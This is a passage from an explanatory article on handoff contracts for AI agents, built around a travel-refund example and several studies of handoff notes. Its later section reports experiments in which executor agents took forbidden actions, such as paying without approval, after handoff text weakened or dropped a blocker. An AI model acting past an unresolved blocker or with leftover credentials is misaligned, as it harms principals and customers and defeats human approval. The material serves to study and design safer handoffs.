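# Handoff contracts for AI agents: what passes to the person or service that takes over, and who holds authority afterwards

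## What is handed over when an AI agent passes on a task?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task for someone by choosing and taking actions, often many in a row. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own traffic, software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled agent actions, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

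When an AI agent cannot finish its task, or is not allowed to, it may hand the task to a person or another service, which has to carry on from where the agent stopped. This is a handoff. The agent is the sender, the person or service that takes over is the receiver, and the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is the principal. A handoff contract states explicitly what passes with the task: the authority to decide and act, the data, and any obligations the sender has not yet met. It need not be a legal contract. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" for something much larger, the gradual delegation of all AI research and development, including safety assessments and deployment decisions, to agents inside the companies that build them.

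In an invented example, a travel company runs a support agent that may refund up to 500 dollars. At 16:40 the agent passes a stranded customer's case to the duty supervisor. By then it has prepared a 1,200-dollar refund, which a separate payments service would execute once the supervisor approves it. The agent has also promised the customer a call by 17:00, scheduled an email to a hotel for 17:30, and is holding a room until 18:00.

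| Left behind at 16:40 | State | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 1,200 dollars | Ready, but nobody may execute it before the supervisor approves | The missing approval is a blocker: an unmet condition that forbids an action until a named party resolves it |
| Call to the customer by 17:00 | Promised, not made | Outstanding obligation: something owed to someone at the moment of handoff and not yet done |
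| Email to a hotel at 17:30 | Goes out unless someone stops it | In-flight action: an action started or scheduled before the handoff whose effect has not yet occurred |
| Room held until 18:00 | In force, then lapses | Effect: a change in the outside world, here one that already exists |

Only the refund waits for the supervisor. The other three items have deadlines that run whether or not she has opened the case.

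### How an agent acts, and why it stops

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model that does the reasoning, tools through which it acts, and instructions that set its behaviour and limits. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. The model only produces output, so to act it writes a call that names an operation and its arguments, for example a refund, with a booking number and an amount. The surrounding software, called the harness, can check the call against its rules and forward it with a credential, a token or key that a system accepts as proof of authority. The receiving service authenticates the caller, checks the request and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

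Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the principal, which is the person or institution that delegates authority. Authority means the right to decide on and carry out a given kind of action for the principal. It does not grow with the model's ability, so a model that reasons well may have no authority to act while a weaker one holds broad credentials.

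A working credential also doesn't show what the principal permitted. Zhu and Cai give the example of the instruction "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. If the travel company wrote the 500-dollar limit only into the agent's instructions, the payments service might well accept a request for 1,200 dollars made with the same key.

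In the travel case, the agent stops because it has reached the limit of its authority. OpenAI's guide gives two main reasons to bring in a person. The agent may have failed more often than a set threshold allows, or its next action may be sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as a large refund. Agents also stop because they lack information or access. Anthropic examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Vague requests accounted for 13% of stops, missing credentials or access for 12%, and requests for approval for 11%. Claude itself sorted the cases, and they all come from one coding product, so the shares may be quite different in customer service.

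Most of those stops were probably not handoffs, because someone who picks an approach or supplies a password gives the agent what it lacked, and the agent carries on. Some interruptions come closer to handoffs. In 7% of them, the person had received enough help to proceed alone, and in another 7%, the person wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code. A handoff that the receiver starts is a takeover. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, but they also let the agent run without step-by-step approval more often. A takeover can therefore happen while the agent is partway through a task, leaving it no chance to prepare the case for whoever takes over.

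*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a person and a machine that pass control back and forth. It compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control with the cost under human control, allowing for the cost of switching. If the person's advantage is large enough, both sides agree to the transfer. The person can also take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine can regain control only by mutual agreement.

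### Delegation, approval and escalation

Authors and software firms use these words loosely, and it matters which one applies, because each leaves a different party in charge.

A delegator assigns work but keeps overall control. OpenAI's developer page *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a manager agent that does this by using specialist agents as tools for bounded jobs. In a handoff, by contrast, control moves to the specialist. In OpenAI's development kit, the first agent hands off a task by calling a tool, and the second starts work at once with the latest state of the conversation. The second agent can hand the task back only if the developer has equipped it to do so.

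In OpenAI's example, a triage agent passes a question about a delivery to an order-management agent. The order agent has a tool for starting refunds, which the triage agent lacks. The receiving agent's powers come from the developer's configuration, while the handoff call transfers control and the conversation. A promise or a spending limit would be passed on only if someone had mentioned it in the conversation.

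In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say delegators should remain able to replace whoever is doing the work partway through. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, they hold B answerable to A for what C does. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the operator left the coding and much of the technical review to agents but stayed in charge of the project. The operator controlled what entered production and what became lasting project context, and kept production data out of the agents' reach.

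An AI agent can hand off the last step before an action takes effect without handing off any decision. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (2026) uses "handoff" for any point where a language model's output goes to another component, and sorts handoffs by what that component receives. The component may receive objectives or candidate solutions and make the choice itself, a configuration to apply, or an intended action to carry out as a privileged executor. The payments service in the travel case is a privileged executor. It would receive an instruction to pay 1,200 dollars and would not be expected to call the customer.

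In an approval, the agent requests one decision and then continues. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the model can still decide that an action is needed, such as cancelling an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. If the travel agent had only asked whether it could refund 1,200 dollars, it would have kept both the case and the 17:00 call. Amazon Web Services, in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advises firms to reserve such pauses for high-risk decisions, because sending every action to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping.

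Escalation is a transfer to someone with more authority. The travel case is both a handoff and an escalation, since the supervisor can approve what the agent cannot. If the case had gone to a second agent with the same $500 limit, it would have been only a handoff. Others use the term more broadly. AWS describes escalation paths for approval requests when the usual reviewer is away, after which the agent may continue. Zhu and Cai count almost anything an agent asks of a person as escalation, including moving a physical object. They regard it as a pattern that has not yet become a general protocol, although existing protocols can pause a task for human input.

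### Authority, responsibility and accountability

A supervisor who receives a case may receive authority, responsibility and accountability, or only some of these. Authority is the right to decide, responsibility here is the duty to get the work done, and accountability is the duty to answer for the result. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) follows the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who explains, and a forum, which evaluates. In the travel case, the supervisor could approve the refund and ask a colleague to make the 17:00 call. She would then have authority over the money and he would be responsible for the call, but she might still have to explain to her manager how the afternoon went.

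A person can easily have one of the three without the others. She may have authority but too little information to use it well, or expertise but no authority, or she may have to answer for a process whose design she cannot change.

Sources disagree on whether accountability can pass to an AI agent. Tomašev and colleagues include it, with authority and responsibility, in what delegation transfers. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) allows only part of it to pass. An agent may act within a delegated boundary and be recorded as the executor, but only an identifiable person or institutional role with the formal authority to do so may accept the remaining risk. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI in smaller companies, assigns all accountability to human roles. For example, an agent may prepare an invoice check, but the finance department remains accountable for the booking and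 payment.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains of delegation, no one may be left to answer for the outcome. They propose fixed points at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for renewed authority. But someone has to be able to pay if that liability falls due, so it presumably ends with a person or an organisation there too. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* leaves open whether the law will ever give AI systems legal personality. Until it does, it is safer for the travel company to assume that authority and work can move at 16:40 but that the company remains answerable to the customer throughout.

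### Who can be in charge afterwards

Four situations are possible once the sender has let go, or has tried to.

In the intended outcome, a single party is in charge. The supervisor has accepted the task, meaning she has explicitly confirmed that she now holds it. Her authority covers the refund, her credentials work, and the agent has stopped acting. This is the only possibility in the robotics model above, where control at each step belongs to either the person or the machine, never to both or neither. A travel company has no such guarantee, because the agent, the supervisor's inbox, the email scheduler and the payments service may each keep a separate record of the case.

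A handoff can also leave nobody in charge. The agent stops at 16:40, but the supervisor is busy with another customer and doesn't open the case until 17:10, by which time nobody has made the call. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that connecting agents and tools does not establish who is responsible for a subtask, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change when one of them cannot deliver. A contract can partly address this by specifying a fallback, which is the action permitted when a condition is unmet or nobody accepts the task. For instance, the agent might make the call itself at 16:55.

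The order of steps in a handoff also matters. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which covers supervisors' control over groups of agents, gives the example of a supervisor who could restrict dispatch by withholding fresh routes. Once other agents kept old plans, the dispatchers no longer needed fresh ones, so the restriction stopped working even though nobody had lifted it. The remedy is to test the new point of intervention, give the supervisor the right to use it, carry over any restriction in force, and retire the old mechanism only when the switch leaves no gap. In a customer's case, the same order would keep the agent responsible for the 17:00 call until the supervisor has accepted it.

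Two parties can be in charge at once if the agent's credential still works after the supervisor has taken over. Zhu and Cai list the persistence of authority separately from the persistence of memory, so ending a conversation, or even deleting everything the agent knew about it, does not withdraw a permission. The permission has to be revoked. Without revocation, the supervisor might approve 1,200 dollars while the agent refunds 500 within its own limit, and the customer would receive 1,700. Or she might make other arrangements for the night, and the email would still reach the hotel at 17:30.

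In the remaining case, one party is answerable while another has the power to act. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, found this split where the AI system acted as arbiter. The system made the decision but the workers remained accountable to customers, so they wanted explanations and alternatives they could pass on. Where the AI only assisted, workers kept both the authority and the accountability. According to *The Integrator Advantage*, a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training, and authority to reject or correct the output. A reviewer without these is "formally responsible but practically powerless". The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they do not effectively control.

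A case can look properly handed off on paper even when the supervisor named on it has no control over the refund. The payments service may accept refunds only from the agent's key, or the money may have left before she read the file. Zhu and Cai observe that if an agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks, the person is notified but has no control. Mirsky and colleagues add that escalation fails when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to use it.

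All four situations can occur in one case. At 17:05, the supervisor may have sole charge of the refund while nobody is in charge of the call. She and the agent may both still be able to change the room booking, and she alone may be answerable for an email that only the agent can stop. A single "owner" field with her name in it would not record these differences, so a handoff contract has to name the party in charge of each item.

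## What does the receiver need to know to carry on with the work?

A supervisor who is properly in charge of the travel case still has to work out what to do next. If she opens it at 16:45, the booking system shows a room held until 18:00, and the payments service shows a 1,200-dollar refund awaiting approval. Neither system shows that the agent had found two nearer hotels full, or that the airline had refused to rebook the customer. She also can't see why the refund is 1,200 dollars, or whether the agent checked that amount against the fare rules or just copied it from the customer's message.

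Systems usually record completed actions, but they often don't record failed attempts, the reason behind a change, or the checks someone made before it. The supervisor can recover part of the missing information by ringing the hotels and looking up the fare rules herself, but the customer expects a call in fifteen minutes.

Many of the measurements of this burden come from programming, where researchers can stop an agent halfway, copy its files exactly and give the same unfinished work to several receivers.

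### What the files leave out

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software with tests that show whether a repair works. An agent running on the language model Qwen began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in all.

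At each point they froze the files and started a new agent on them under four conditions. The new agent always received the original task and the files. In one condition it received nothing else, and in the other three it also received either the full log of the first agent's commands, edits and test output, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each took the receiver's role, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events per run (an event is an action by the model or a response from a tool) and the share of tasks solved.

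| Receiver | Files only | Full log | Free summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every form of record cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the text the model had to process by 42% to 63%. KC and Budathoki call the extra effort caused by a poor record "handoff debt". The saving persisted when they repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, and when Gemma or Devstral did the first part of the work.

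The gains in tasks solved were smaller and uneven. With the full log, all three receivers solved more tasks, by 6 to 15 percentage points. With a summary or a structured note, only Devstral's gain was statistically significant. Devstral's gains are the most reliable, because the researchers made nine comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the full-log results for Qwen and Gemma barely passed the usual threshold. Devstral was also the weakest of the three when the receivers had only the files. A capable receiver can apparently reconstruct much of the missing information with extra work, while a weaker one fails more often.

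The record mattered most after a failed test. At that point the files contain the latest edit, but they don't show which test failed or that the edit was a response to it. Starting from the files alone, Devstral needed a median of 191 events and solved 19.4% of the tasks. With the log or the summary, it solved 38.7%. After the first edit, when there was little history to pass on, Qwen gained about one point from the log and nothing from the structured note. The Devstral comparison rests on 31 handoffs and the Qwen comparison on 75, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

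In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already repaired the fault before the interruption, and the receiver only had to leave the repair intact. Devstral failed the task in 14 of those 61 cases when given only the files, and in one when given a free summary. A receiver who doesn't know what the sender checked may undo good work, as the supervisor might if she recalculated a correct refund and got it wrong.

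### Full log, free summary or structured note

The full log gave the best results in most of these comparisons, but it is long. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the log, 9,800 with the summary and 10,000 with the structured note. About 7,200 characters of each prompt were the task and the standing instructions, so a typical note added less than 3,000. The longest prompt with a log was 471,000 characters.

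Although a log takes an agent longer to read at the start, agents that received one explored less afterwards, and their total reading over the whole run fell by half or more. However, Qwen processed the least text when given the summary, while Devstral processed the least when given the full log. A log also keeps growing as the work goes on, and it may contain personal data that the receiver has no right to see.

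Software fills some fields of the structured note directly from the log and the files, such as which files changed, which test ran last and its result. A language model on the sender's side writes the others: its understanding of the problem, the work done, the failures observed, what remains uncertain, what might need undoing and what to do next. This division helps in a sudden takeover, because software can still produce the note as long as a log exists. It also lets the receiver tell which entries come from the log and which are the model's own account.

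KC and Budathoki looked at individual cases to see where each form failed. In one, only the receiver with the full log solved the task. In another, only the structured note worked, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the first agent's partial repair. In a third, the receivers with the log and the summary solved the task, but the receiver with the structured note failed, and that note left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests. Some short notes omitted an exact command or a warning. Some receivers followed a mistaken interpretation despite instructions to treat the record as history and verify it. Receivers with logs sometimes spent effort separating dead ends from useful evidence.

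On these numbers, a summary and a structured note work about equally well. The better argument for fixed fields is that they make omissions visible. If the field for the last test is empty, the receiver knows to ask, whereas she has no hint that a fluent summary has left the test out. In the travel case, "fare rules checked" would also be more useful with the result attached, because otherwise the supervisor has only the agent's word that the check was done.

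### When each note comes from the previous note

A case may change hands several times, and each sender may then write a new note from the one it received. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how this affects the knowledge in the notes. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps and has to work out the rules. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the player has done everything else in time.

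Each game's rules fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of rounds when it received such a note from the game's designer, and in 0.6% without a note. If agents passing notes to each other do badly, neither the length limit nor an inability to act on a good note can fully explain it.

Agents played each game for eight rounds, each scored from 0 to 5. The starting position changed every time, so a rule helped the next player but a list of moves did not. Liu compared four arrangements. The scores below are for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged over rounds five to eight, on the ten games where note-passing lowered its score the most.

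| Arrangement | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: one agent throughout | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |
| F: new agent each round | Record of all earlier rounds | No note | 4.29 |
| C: new agent each round | 300-character note | Record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| R: new agent each round | 300-character note | Previous note and one round | 1.65 |

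Neighbouring rows differ in one respect only, so the total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing agents, F − C the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R the further loss from compressing it repeatedly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the total loss was 2.59 points. Changing agents caused no loss (−0.05), one compression accounted for 0.82 points, and repeated compression accounted for 1.82, or 70% of the total. Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, where a single compression accounted for slightly more.

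Liu chose these games because they had the largest losses, which probably exaggerates the effect. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points by passing notes, and giving the writer access to the full record recovered 0.39 points, still more than half of the loss.

The notes show how the loss happens. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a fact right in one note, the next note also had it right 89% of the time, but the next writer supplied a missing fact only 14% of the time. Some rules become apparent only when a player compares several rounds, and each writer had seen just one. Writers therefore left out observations whose importance they couldn't yet recognise, and their successors couldn't recover them.

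Instructions to the writer made little difference. Liu asked the writer to revise the inherited note, and separately to write a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, which resembles a structured note. On the ten games with the largest losses, the revision scored 1.98 and the ledger 1.57, against 1.65 for the plain request. A longer note of 1,500 characters helped more, raising the score to 3.83. A good template can only prompt a writer for what it has understood. The practical remedy is to keep the log and write each new note from it, even if the receiver never reads the log.

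All six models lost some of what a single agent learned. The two strongest lost 19% and 26%, and the others lost 30% to 48%. A chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent stood after two and a half to four rounds. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing on games it could solve within two rounds, but about one point on games that took it more than four rounds or that it never solved. With a stronger model, the loss therefore shifts to harder tasks. This matters for handoffs because agents tend to pass on the cases they could not finish, which may well be the ones they understood least. The games are artificial, however, and Liu has not released the code, so the result is harder for others to check.

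A note can work much better when the writer knows in advance what the receiver will need. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had a small language model keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from several steps earlier, identified only by number. Either one agent did the whole job in a single growing conversation, or a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note of about 200 words. The researchers told each writer to include the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions.

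The fresh agents did better at every ledger length. They reached the correct final balance on 64% of the 20-transaction ledgers, compared with 49% for the single agent. At 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and at 100 they were 10% and zero. As the single agent's history grew, its error rate per transaction rose from under 3% at the start to 71% once the conversation exceeded 36,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In a separate calibration, Anchan and Sen could not distinguish the loss caused by the note itself from zero.

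The travel case contains both kinds of knowledge. A fixed list can ensure that the supervisor learns of the 17:00 call and the room hold. She is much less likely to learn from it why the airline keeps refusing the customer if the agent never found out.

### Taking over from a weaker or a stronger model

The receivers in *Handoff Debt* were models of similar size. An escalation usually goes to someone more capable, and in that case a full record of the sender's work can do harm. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap and a strong model partway through each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used one pair from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The edited files always stayed in place, and the receiver got the full log, a summary written by either model, or no log.

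On the Claude tasks that reached the switch, the cheap model alone solved 60.7% and the strong model alone solved 79.2%. When the strong model took over from the cheap one, it solved 69.2% with the full log and 72.4% without it. The gap was larger in the GPT pair, where the strong model solved 67.5% with the log and 79.7% without it. For Claude, taking over with the log cost an average of $1.61 per task. Discarding the cheap model's work at the switch and letting the strong model start afresh would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. For GPT, by contrast, taking over with the log cost less than using the strong model throughout.

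The log did help when a strong model handed over to a cheap one. The cheap Claude model solved 65.6% of tasks with the log and 60.9% without it. For GPT, the figures were 81.0% and 75.4%. Ganz and colleagues use "handoff tax" to mean the limited benefit of switching from a cheap model to a strong one with a full log. Anchan and Sen use the same phrase for the loss at a handoff between agents of the same model.

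These results seem to conflict with those of KC and Budathoki, whose receivers solved the fewest tasks overall when they had only the files. Relative ability is one likely reason, because a strong model may be misled by a weaker model's mistakes. The studies also presented the log differently. KC and Budathoki labelled it as another agent's work and told the receiver to verify it, whereas Ganz and colleagues inserted it into the conversation without announcing that the model had changed. When Ganz and colleagues added an announcement for Claude, the share of tasks solved rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so the missing label explains little. But they did not tell the receiver to doubt the log, and no experiment here varied both the warning and the gap in ability.

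How useful the full conversation is to the receiver also depends on the task. In another test, users revealed their requirements over several turns, and the strong Claude model took over with the full conversation. It recovered 86% of its advantage over the cheap model, compared with 47% in the coding tasks. The conversation contained the task itself, so a receiver without it would have been missing requirements. Customer service is more like this test than like coding. The supervisor needs to know what the customer said, which attempts failed and what their results were, but she may be better off without the agent's theory of the case, at least until she has looked at the evidence. Ganz and colleagues did not test such a selective record but suggest it as future work.

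### Shift handovers in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem between people for much longer. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes how a doctor who comes on for the night is responsible for more patients than during the day, knows few of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues. Amy Starmer and her team developed a handover scheme called I-PASS in 2011, and *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists its five elements. The sender gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient's case, a list of actions, and then what to watch for and how to respond if things change. The receiver finishes with a synthesis.

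The patient summary is similar in content to the coding notes. It covers the events before admission, the course of treatment and the current plan. Two other elements, illness severity and contingency planning, have no counterpart among the fields that KC and Budathoki used. The receiver can use illness severity to decide which case to look at first, which matters to a supervisor with a queue. Contingency planning covers what she should do if something changes, such as the hotel cancelling the room.

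In the synthesis, the receiver sums up the handover in her own words. If the supervisor listed a refund to decide, a call to make by 17:00 and a room that lapses at 18:00, the sender could point out that she had missed the 17:30 email. None of the agent experiments above included such an exchange. In the closest condition, the incoming model wrote its own summary from the log, but nobody checked it for errors. This summary did slightly worse than the outgoing model's for Claude and equally well for GPT when the strong model took over.

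The best-known figures for I-PASS come from a large study of resident physicians, doctors still in specialist training, at several hospitals. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* reports 24 medical errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions at the start. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that errors later fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, though the emergency-department paper gives 26% for errors. The hospitals introduced the mnemonic together with training and an electronic handover tool, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from the receiver's summary.

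Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers from before and after the intervention. Eighteen months after it, eight of nine quality elements had improved, but readmissions within 30 or 90 days and urinary tract infections showed no statistically significant difference. A company that counts only complete handoff forms could likewise see that count rise without measurably better outcomes for its customers.

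### When the receiver is a person

Part of the evidence from agents should apply to people. If the files don't record a failed test, a human programmer will also have to run it again or do without it. But the sizes of the effects may differ for people, because an agent can take in 87,000 characters at once, while a person would need about an hour to read that much (roughly 14,000 words). A note of 3,000 characters takes two or three minutes. The full log's advantage would probably disappear for a supervisor with fifteen minutes to spare, who would do better with a short note and a log she can search.

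KC and Budathoki counted events and text rather than working time, so their savings of 20% to 59% do not show how much time a supervisor would save. The receivers in their study started immediately and had no other cases. A human receiver may be tired or busy, but can also call the hotel, remember the customer from last month or ask the agent a question if it is still running.

People may be better than agents at passing on what they have learned. Liu modelled the games on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each person had two attempts and left a message for the next. These chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts, but Liu's chains of agents did not. However, Liu changed the starting position each time, and many of the rules took more than one round to discover, so the comparison does not show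 whether people would lose less in handoffs on the same games. It also did not include a person taking over from an agent.

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a record for a human receiver. A second agent monitors the first and hands the task to a person when it detects signs of trouble, such as the same call repeated three times. It passes on the conversation, the original request, partial results, the state of the task and an explanation of why the first agent stopped. In automated trials, the success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. But only three of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff, and Xu counts one of those as a success, so handoffs can't account for the improvement. The average run lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for anyone to have read an explanation.

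A useful test would give supervisors the same half-finished cases with different records, much as KC and Budathoki did with agents. It could measure how long each supervisor takes to make a correct decision, how often she repeats work the agent already did, and which deadlines she misses while reading the record.

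## Why do conditions and prohibitions lose their force on the way?

A receiver can know every fact and still do something the principal has forbidden. Suppose the supervisor is too busy to decide on the 1,200-dollar refund and passes the case to a second agent for the evening. She writes, "Refund of $1,200 prepared, approval to follow, customer waiting." The agent could take this to mean that it should wait for approval, or that it should pay now and approval will come later. If it chooses the second interpretation and the payments service accepts its key, nothing will stop the payment.

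*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic availability, where a handoff still mentions a condition, from operational preservation, where the condition still restricts what the receiver may do. In its opening example, an agent has to send a redacted summary about a vendor outside the company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer notices this, but the handoff text then describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

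### An experiment with blockers

Sun and colleagues built tasks around office requests such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. Each task had an unresolved blocker and a fixed list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. A model with access to the full record reviewed the request and identified the blocker. A generator then wrote a handoff with text, a recommended action and several status fields. Finally, an executor chose an action using the handoff, the goal and the list of actions, without access to the full policy or the record of approvals.

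The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every one of them, so any failure must have arisen later. Sun and colleagues describe a blocker by four fields:

z = (s, q, o, f)

Here s is the stop status, q the unmet condition, o the person or role that can resolve it, and f the fallback. In the refund example, s is "do not pay", q is the missing approval for the 1,200 dollars, o is the duty supervisor, and f might be to keep the refund prepared and tell the customer a decision is pending.

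When the handoff carried the original blocker forward unchanged, no executor chose a forbidden action. The researchers then had the generator write handoffs under five kinds of pressure that also occur in office work. They counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or dropped a field that the receiver needed. The table gives the most damaging version of each kind of pressure, with invented wording for the refund.

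| What happens to the blocker | How the refund note might read | Weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression drops fields | "Customer stranded, $1,200 refund prepared." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| The approval becomes the next party's business | "Check approval if you think it's needed, then pay." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurances drown out the objection | "Everyone agrees this refund is low-risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
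| The blocker becomes a detail of an existing plan | "Pay refund, call customer, file approval." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| An earlier case replaces the current approval | "We approved the same refund last week." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The generated handoffs contained similar changes. One summary omitted that an approval was not transferable, so the approval for one ticket appeared to cover a copy of it. In another case, the plan treated a document as ready to share once it was redacted, although it still lacked approval. An expired exception with a different scope became a reason to proceed, with escalation only if someone still had doubts. When a handoff left the approval to the next party, it no longer named who had to obtain it, and an old memory note could look like permission.

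Compression weakened more blockers than letting the next party decide whether approval was needed, but it led to forbidden actions only about half as often. This is probably because "check if you think it's needed" lets the executor decide whether to seek approval, while a summary that leaves out the approval requirement only omits information. The summary's format also mattered. Compression that kept the fixed fields weakened 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions.

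The executor was instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. A more suspicious executor would presumably have taken fewer forbidden actions, so the rates of forbidden action apply to a receiver that trusts the handoff. These instructions didn't affect the rates of weakening, because the generator had already written the handoff.

The models also differed widely in how often they weakened blockers. Over all conditions, including those with an intact blocker, DeepSeek's V4 Pro weakened 65% to 70%, depending on whether it used extended reasoning, while the largest Qwen model weakened 16%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 23% but never chose a forbidden action. A company that counted only improper payments would miss the problem with GPT-5.4-mini's handoffs, nearly a quarter of which would be unsafe for a less careful receiver.

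### Repairing the record or checking before the action

Two obvious remedies are to restore the blocker in the handoff and to have the executor check for itself whether it has permission. To compare them, Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per remedy.

Without a remedy, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and chose no forbidden actions. Telling the executors to check the visible authorisation, without changing the handoff, reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. A stricter instruction, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to ask a person for approval each reduced forbidden actions to zero.

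For a single decision, the remedies work about equally well, but 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a weakened blocker after the check. In the travel case, the evening agent might check the authorisation and hold the refund but leave "approval to follow" in the note. The night-shift agent may then pay the refund if it doesn't make the same check.

Repairing the note requires knowing what the blocker originally was. The researchers had the correct fields, but a company may discover the damage only when it compares the note with the policy. Their repair also replaced the recommended action when it restored the fallback, so the executor got a better suggestion as well as a better description. A check just before payment can catch an error that nobody has noticed in the note. It makes sense to use both the repair and the check, and to correct the note whenever the check contradicts it. The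 next section covers how a payments service can use credentials and limits to enforce such a check.

### Why the stop label mattered most

Sun and colleagues also restored one field at a time, with 64 newly generated handoffs for each version.

| Field restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can resolve it | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0.0% |
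| All four | 0.0% |

Stating that the condition was unmet made surprisingly little difference. The executor could accept that "the supervisor has not approved the refund" and still treat the missing approval as an unfinished detail. The stop label adds that the executor therefore may not pay.

The test's design explains part of this result. The executor's instructions required it to use a fallback when it saw an explicit blocker, so the label triggered a rule the executor already had. In the test with the 64 reused handoffs, leaving out only the stop label cut recognition to 40.6% and let 7.0% of forbidden actions through. Leaving out any other single field let none through. The version without the label still named the forbidden action, which probably kept the 7.0% low.

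A label alone would still be a poor contract. A receiver who knows only that she must stop can't tell when she may continue or whom to ask, and she may leave the customer waiting all night. The experiment measured one choice per handoff, so its figures don't include such delays.

The results also have limited reach because the tasks were synthetic, the permissions never changed during an episode, and the executors only requested actions from a list. In a real company, approvals arrive and expire, so a receiver must also recognise when a blocker no longer applies. The main finding is much firmer than any claim about how often handoffs lose the name of the person who can resolve the blocker. Five AI models that judged a sample of the handoffs agreed with each other on this field 93% of the time, but their majority agreed with the researchers' automatic checker only 65% of the time. On whether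 the blocker as a whole still worked, the majority and the checker agreed in 93% of cases.

### Constraint drift between agents

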